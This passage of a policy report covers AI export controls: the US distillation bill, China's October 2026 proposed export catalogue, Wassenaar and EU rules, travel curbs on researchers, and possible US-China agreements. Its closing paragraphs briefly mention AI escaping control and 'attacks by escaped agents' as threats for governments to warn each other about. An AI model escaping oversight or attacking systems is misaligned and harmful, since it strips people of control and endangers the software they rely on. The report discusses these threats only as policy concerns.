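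Adding a Chinese company to the list might achieve less than expected. Chinese companies already face restrictions on advanced chips, and a listing does not stop a reseller from opening accounts or an American from downloading open weights. Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, was already on the list when it released a new open-weight model in 2026. According to the House committees, an American developer found in September that this model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. The listing may still have slowed Zhipu, but it did not stop the company from building a competitive model.

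The main bill on distillation is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it on April 15, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 0 a week later, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

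As introduced, the bill would give the State Department 180 days to identify, with other agencies, foreign organisations that carry out "model extraction attacks" or run networks of fraudulent accounts. The department would publish a list of the attackers. A government committee would then have to vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their American assets, though neither penalty is mandatory. The required vote appears to cover only attacks after the first assessment, so the campaigns that prompted the bill might not trigger one.

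The bill defines an extraction attack as unauthorised use of a closed American model to develop or improve another one, where the user evades access controls, uses false credentials or simply breaks terms that forbid such training. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), which supports the bill in principle, considers this definition too broad. A company writes its own terms and can change them, so it could in effect decide what exposes a foreigner to federal sanctions.

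The definition also reaches beyond China. Any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack counts as an "entity of concern". That could include a university researcher in an allied country who trained a small model on Claude's answers without permission. 何 (2026) reports in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* that critics want the bill to apply only where there is both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to protect open-source and safety research. They also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each organisation it lists, instead of relying on accusations from AI companies.

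These changes would make the bill fairer but not much faster. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about four months after publishing the weights of Kimi K3, so a company could finish another model before officials completed a 180-day assessment. Two smaller bipartisan proposals would help developers respond sooner. One would make it easier for laboratories to share information about distillation and other threats, according to *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. The other would have NIST write guidance on defending against distillation, CyberScoop reported in October in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

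## Dealing with other countries' rules

A laboratory can keep a method secret, and its government can forbid it to share the method abroad, but neither can stop a foreign laboratory from discovering the same method and publishing it. Suppose an American laboratory withholds a result that five foreign laboratories are pursuing, each of which would need two years on average to find it and would then publish. If they work independently and their chance of success stays constant over time, the first publication comes after 4.8 months on average. Persuading one of the five to stay silent extends the average wait to only six months, while persuading four extends it to two years.

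An agreement therefore achieves little until nearly everyone capable of the work has joined. Woodward and Rogoyski cite American encryption controls in the 1990s as a failure of this kind. Knowledge of cryptography spread through academic papers and open-source software, and companies lobbied against the rules until the government relaxed them.

Frontier models have fewer possible publishers, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run them. How well American limits work therefore depends more on China's decisions than on any other country's.

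### China's proposed controls

On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions to the country's catalogue of controlled technologies (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The Commerce Ministry explained when it last revised the catalogue, in July 2025, that nobody may export technologies listed as prohibited and that companies need a licence to export those listed as restricted. Companies can export unlisted technologies freely but have to register the contract.

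According to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), the AI additions include methods for training large models. American export rules probably cover few such methods. Other entries come from Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ministry's briefing and an explainer by Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV:

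- **Data:** China would prohibit exports of models trained on the country's "core" data and restrict those trained on "important" data, whatever their size.
- **Sensitive uses:** Agents above a certain performance would need a licence. Companies could not export them at all if they were built mainly for defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure.
- **Hardware:** The restrictions would cover designs for advanced AI chips and the fast connections between chips in large clusters.
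- **Hacking:** China would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws.

Yuyuan Tantian also mentions three numerical thresholds: more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and abilities that rank among the world's ten best. It does not explain how they combine, but 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that models above 2 trillion parameters would face restrictions.

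The compute threshold is the same as in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule and would go out of date in the same way. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below it, and Chinese laboratories have fewer chips, so this threshold alone would probably catch few Chinese models. A world ranking keeps up with progress automatically. But a developer cannot know a model's rank until someone has compared it with its competitors, and officials would have to choose the tests.

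### What the proposal leaves free

The proposed controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. The ministry's spokesperson therefore excluded hosted access, so foreigners could use even a restricted model through an API, a website or an app. Small versions that run on a customer's own device would also be exempt. Companies would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, though a Chinese company using its own overseas cloud might get one automatically.

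The controls would not cover technology already made public through an open-source release or an academic paper. New open-source releases would get automatic licences, which the ministry expects to issue almost as soon as a company files. In practice this is close to an exemption, but the government would learn of each release in advance and could later stop approving releases automatically. The spokesperson did not explain how officials would treat a paper that revealed a restricted method for the first time.

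The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from July, described meetings where the Commerce Ministry and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI discussed tighter limits on overseas access to both closed and open models. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed three tiers for open-source AI. Developers would only file a notice for basic tools but would undergo a security review for more advanced ones. The government would bar the most sensitive models from public release or keep them in the country.

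Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) that Beijing has allowed open releases so far because they put Chinese technology into products around the world and help start-ups attract money and staff. He adds that they help companies with too few chips to serve users while training the next model, because users can run the models on their own chips. If he is right, American chip controls have given Chinese laboratories another reason to publish the kind of weights that American laboratories withhold.

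Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this policy, since the government already monitors its domestic internet closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change it. Such an attack, if carried out with a Chinese open-weight model, could lead Beijing to restrict later models.

### The registration duty

Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies on October 16, before the consultation began to produce any changes. They must register before they:

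- transfer ownership of a technology to someone abroad;
- license a technology in China for use abroad;
- let a foreign entity become the owner or controller of the company that holds it.

The ministry can add other situations by notice. A company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list, then reports the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. The rules also cover exports already under way.

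About a week later, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the steps for open releases and overseas licensing. 财联社 adds that MiniMax's registration covered some recent and forthcoming models. A securities analyst told the outlet that this should reassure foreign customers worried about the legal position of Chinese models. A start-up founder said small companies had been guessing where the limits were and had held back abroad.

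ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registrations did not open a new market. The registrations show that two prominent companies could register quickly, but they are weaker evidence of how officials would handle a licence application, since a company that registers only supplies information.

The consultation closed on November 15. Registration is due to continue until the revised catalogue takes effect, and the catalogue's final terms could differ from the October proposal. Two lawyers who joined the earlier discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that officials had changed some of the AI entries to keep up with the industry and had accepted many of the companies' suggestions. The companies now wanted to know whether they would get clearer instructions on how to comply.

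### Where Washington and Beijing draw the line

| What a company wants to do | United States | China's October proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Let foreigners use a hosted model | Usually free; the June 2026 letters required a licence for two models | Free, even if the model is restricted |
| Install a closed model on a foreign customer's servers | No general rule on weights since the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule | Licence needed if the model is restricted |
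| Publish new weights | Generally free | Automatic licence if the model is restricted |
| Send a secret training method abroad | Probably free to most destinations | Licence needed if the method is restricted |
| Explain a secret method to a foreign employee at home | Counts as an export to the employee's country | Not among the stated reasons to register |

The Chinese proposal distinguishes using a model from possessing it, and would require a licence only where the developer could lose control of the technology. The June letters to Anthropic, by contrast, required a licence for access that the company could withdraw at any time.

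The American letters did address a danger that the Chinese line does not cover. Someone abroad can use a hosted model to attack a network without possessing the model, and a rival can distil its answers. China would have to rely on the developer's safeguards, or on other laws, to prevent either. Beijing could also restrict hosted access later, as officials discussed in the summer.

China presents its proposal as neutral between countries, unlike the AI Diffusion Rule with its country tiers. That is mostly fair, because the proposal's entries describe technologies, data and uses. But members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get easier terms for some joint work, so the recipient's country would still matter.

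Both systems have the same gap in how they treat publication. A Chinese company might have to wait for permission to install a restricted model for one foreign bank, yet automatically get a licence to publish the weights for everyone. The Chinese government would at least know about the release beforehand, while the US government has to rely on developers to volunteer that information.

### Wassenaar and European rules

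Many other countries base their export rules on the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group that added "intrusion software" in 2013. Its members apply the lists through their own laws. Controlled "technology" can be technical data, such as formulae and manuals, or technical assistance, which includes teaching someone.

The European Union applies these lists through Regulation 2021/821, which replaced the regulation that Dutch officials used against Fouchier's H5N1 paper. Emailing controlled software or technology to someone outside the EU counts as an export, as does letting them download it or describing the technology to them over the telephone. Explaining the technology to a Chinese colleague in the same Paris office is not an export, although separate rules on technical assistance may apply if the work concerns weapons.

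Deciding whether an AI method is controlled is usually harder than deciding whether it has crossed a border. SIPRI explains that software not on a control list can still be controlled if someone "specially designed or modified" it to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Governments interpret that phrase differently, so one country might require a licence for a model that another lets companies export without one.

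Training data raises a similar problem. Raw photographs have no particular military purpose, but a set labelled with every type of tank indicates much more clearly what the finished model is for. SIPRI suggests that exporters look for such signs of intention at each stage of development. This should work for a model built to recognise targets, but a general-purpose language model may have no apparent military purpose until a customer connects it to a weapon.

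States also have no shared standard for which military uses of AI are most dangerous. Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons give licensing officers clear reasons to refuse an export, but nothing equivalent exists for AI that helps choose targets. SIPRI recommends that governments publish how they interpret export controls and add specific entries to their control lists, for example for facial recognition. This would help exporters of specialised systems, but it would help less with training methods, which improve many kinds of model at once.

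The Wassenaar Arrangement is also poorly suited to settling matters between Washington and Beijing, because China is not a member. Russia is a member, and it can block any new entry on AI because the group changes its control lists by consensus.

### Limits on people

China is also trying to keep know-how in the country by controlling where researchers go. The Straits Times has reported that China extended travel curbs to top AI staff at private companies. A travel ban can stop a researcher from taking a job in California or revealing know-how at a conference there. American deemed-export rules do not stop an American citizen who moves abroad from doing either, provided he does not take controlled technology with him.

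Travel curbs are a crude way to protect a method. A researcher who cannot leave China can still publish a paper, and one who expects to lose the right to travel may leave early or choose another field. The curbs would probably do more to stop researchers emigrating than to stop individual ideas spreading.

Chinese authorities are also watching companies that move abroad. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. According to The Straits Times, officials also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups had broken export law by moving abroad. The October registration duty covers changes of control because a foreign buyer can acquire a whole team along with its code and unpublished methods.

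The United States has benefited from foreign researchers for decades, but fewer are now arriving. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen 89% since 2017, including an 80% fall in 2025 alone. Export controls may have had little to do with the decline, but researchers who stay abroad take their next ideas to foreign laboratories, where American licensing officers have much less power.

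### Countries that depend on both

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, but they can lose access to models developed abroad. After the June letters, businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without warning. Their contracts usually gave them no remedy, because the law had forced Anthropic to withdraw the models. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

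How much losing access matters to national security depends on how useful frontier models are to defenders. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best public model in early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one 18 months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65. Defenders could use similar models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. But most successful break-ins still exploit ordinary failings, such as missing patches and default passwords, which a country can correct without a frontier model. Losing access for 18 days was therefore more serious as a warning than as an immediate danger.

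Most countries cannot build a national alternative. The cost of training a leading model has grown by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, so a government that matched the leaders once would soon fall behind. Woodward and Rogoyski instead recommend a mix of measures, including regional projects, local control over how models run, and open-weight models as insurance.

An open-weight model protects well against a sudden shutdown, because no foreign government can disable a copy running on local machines. The protection weakens over time. If Beijing stopped new releases, existing copies would keep working but fall further behind with each new closed model. A country that switched from American APIs to Chinese weights would still depend on one foreign government for its next upgrade.

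Woodward and Rogoyski also propose negotiated guarantees of access. They compare frontier AI to satellite navigation, where the possibility that Washington would deny access to GPS helped persuade even its allies to build a rival system. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own networks. An American promise not to cut off access to AI would meet the same distrust, especially since the June order exempted no allies at first.

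A guarantee would be worth little unless it corrected what went wrong in June. The United States could publish its grounds for suspending a model, give allied governments notice except in an emergency, and let their hospitals and security agencies keep using the model under supervision. Developers could also promise to keep an older model available during a suspension. Allies would still need a fallback, because no president is likely to give up the power to stop a dangerous model.

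### What Washington and Beijing could agree on

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. Neither step limits what laboratories publish or whose models people may use. A month later, the spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry gave the clearest sign of interest in those subjects by calling for talks with other countries on the risks of AI technology spreading and escaping control.

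The United States and China seem unable to reach a general agreement to withhold training methods. Each regards better methods as part of its competition with the other, and inspectors would struggle to find secret research that needs only a few chips. American accusations of distillation make trust harder. China would also give up the influence it gains from open models while the United States kept its advantage in chips, so China would probably demand relief from the chip controls in return.

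The two governments have more in common on hacking. Beijing proposes to prohibit exports of AI technology that generates malicious code, and Washington cut off Fable 5 because of a similar fear. They could agree on a short list of dangerous abilities to test for before a developer publishes weights. One good argument for this, from Yuyuan Tantian, is that testing a model for danger costs far less than training it, so a country does not need to lead in AI to check another country's claims.

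Such tests can fit into a normal release, as they did with Kimi K3. The British and American institutes published their assessment a week after Moonshot opened hosted access and four days before it released the weights. Under a modest agreement, a developer would give both governments hosted access for a few weeks before publishing weights, and either government could use the incident channel to warn of a serious problem. The developer's own government would still decide whether to stop the release, so neither country would have to accept a foreign veto.

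Even this would require each side to let the other examine its best open models early, and a tester who found a new method of attack might withhold it for an intelligence agency to use. The governments could start by warning each other about dangerous releases, thefts of weights and attacks by escaped agents, which would reveal less than sharing models early. These warnings could give the people who maintain vulnerable software a few more days to fix it, though they would not stop a model from spreading.
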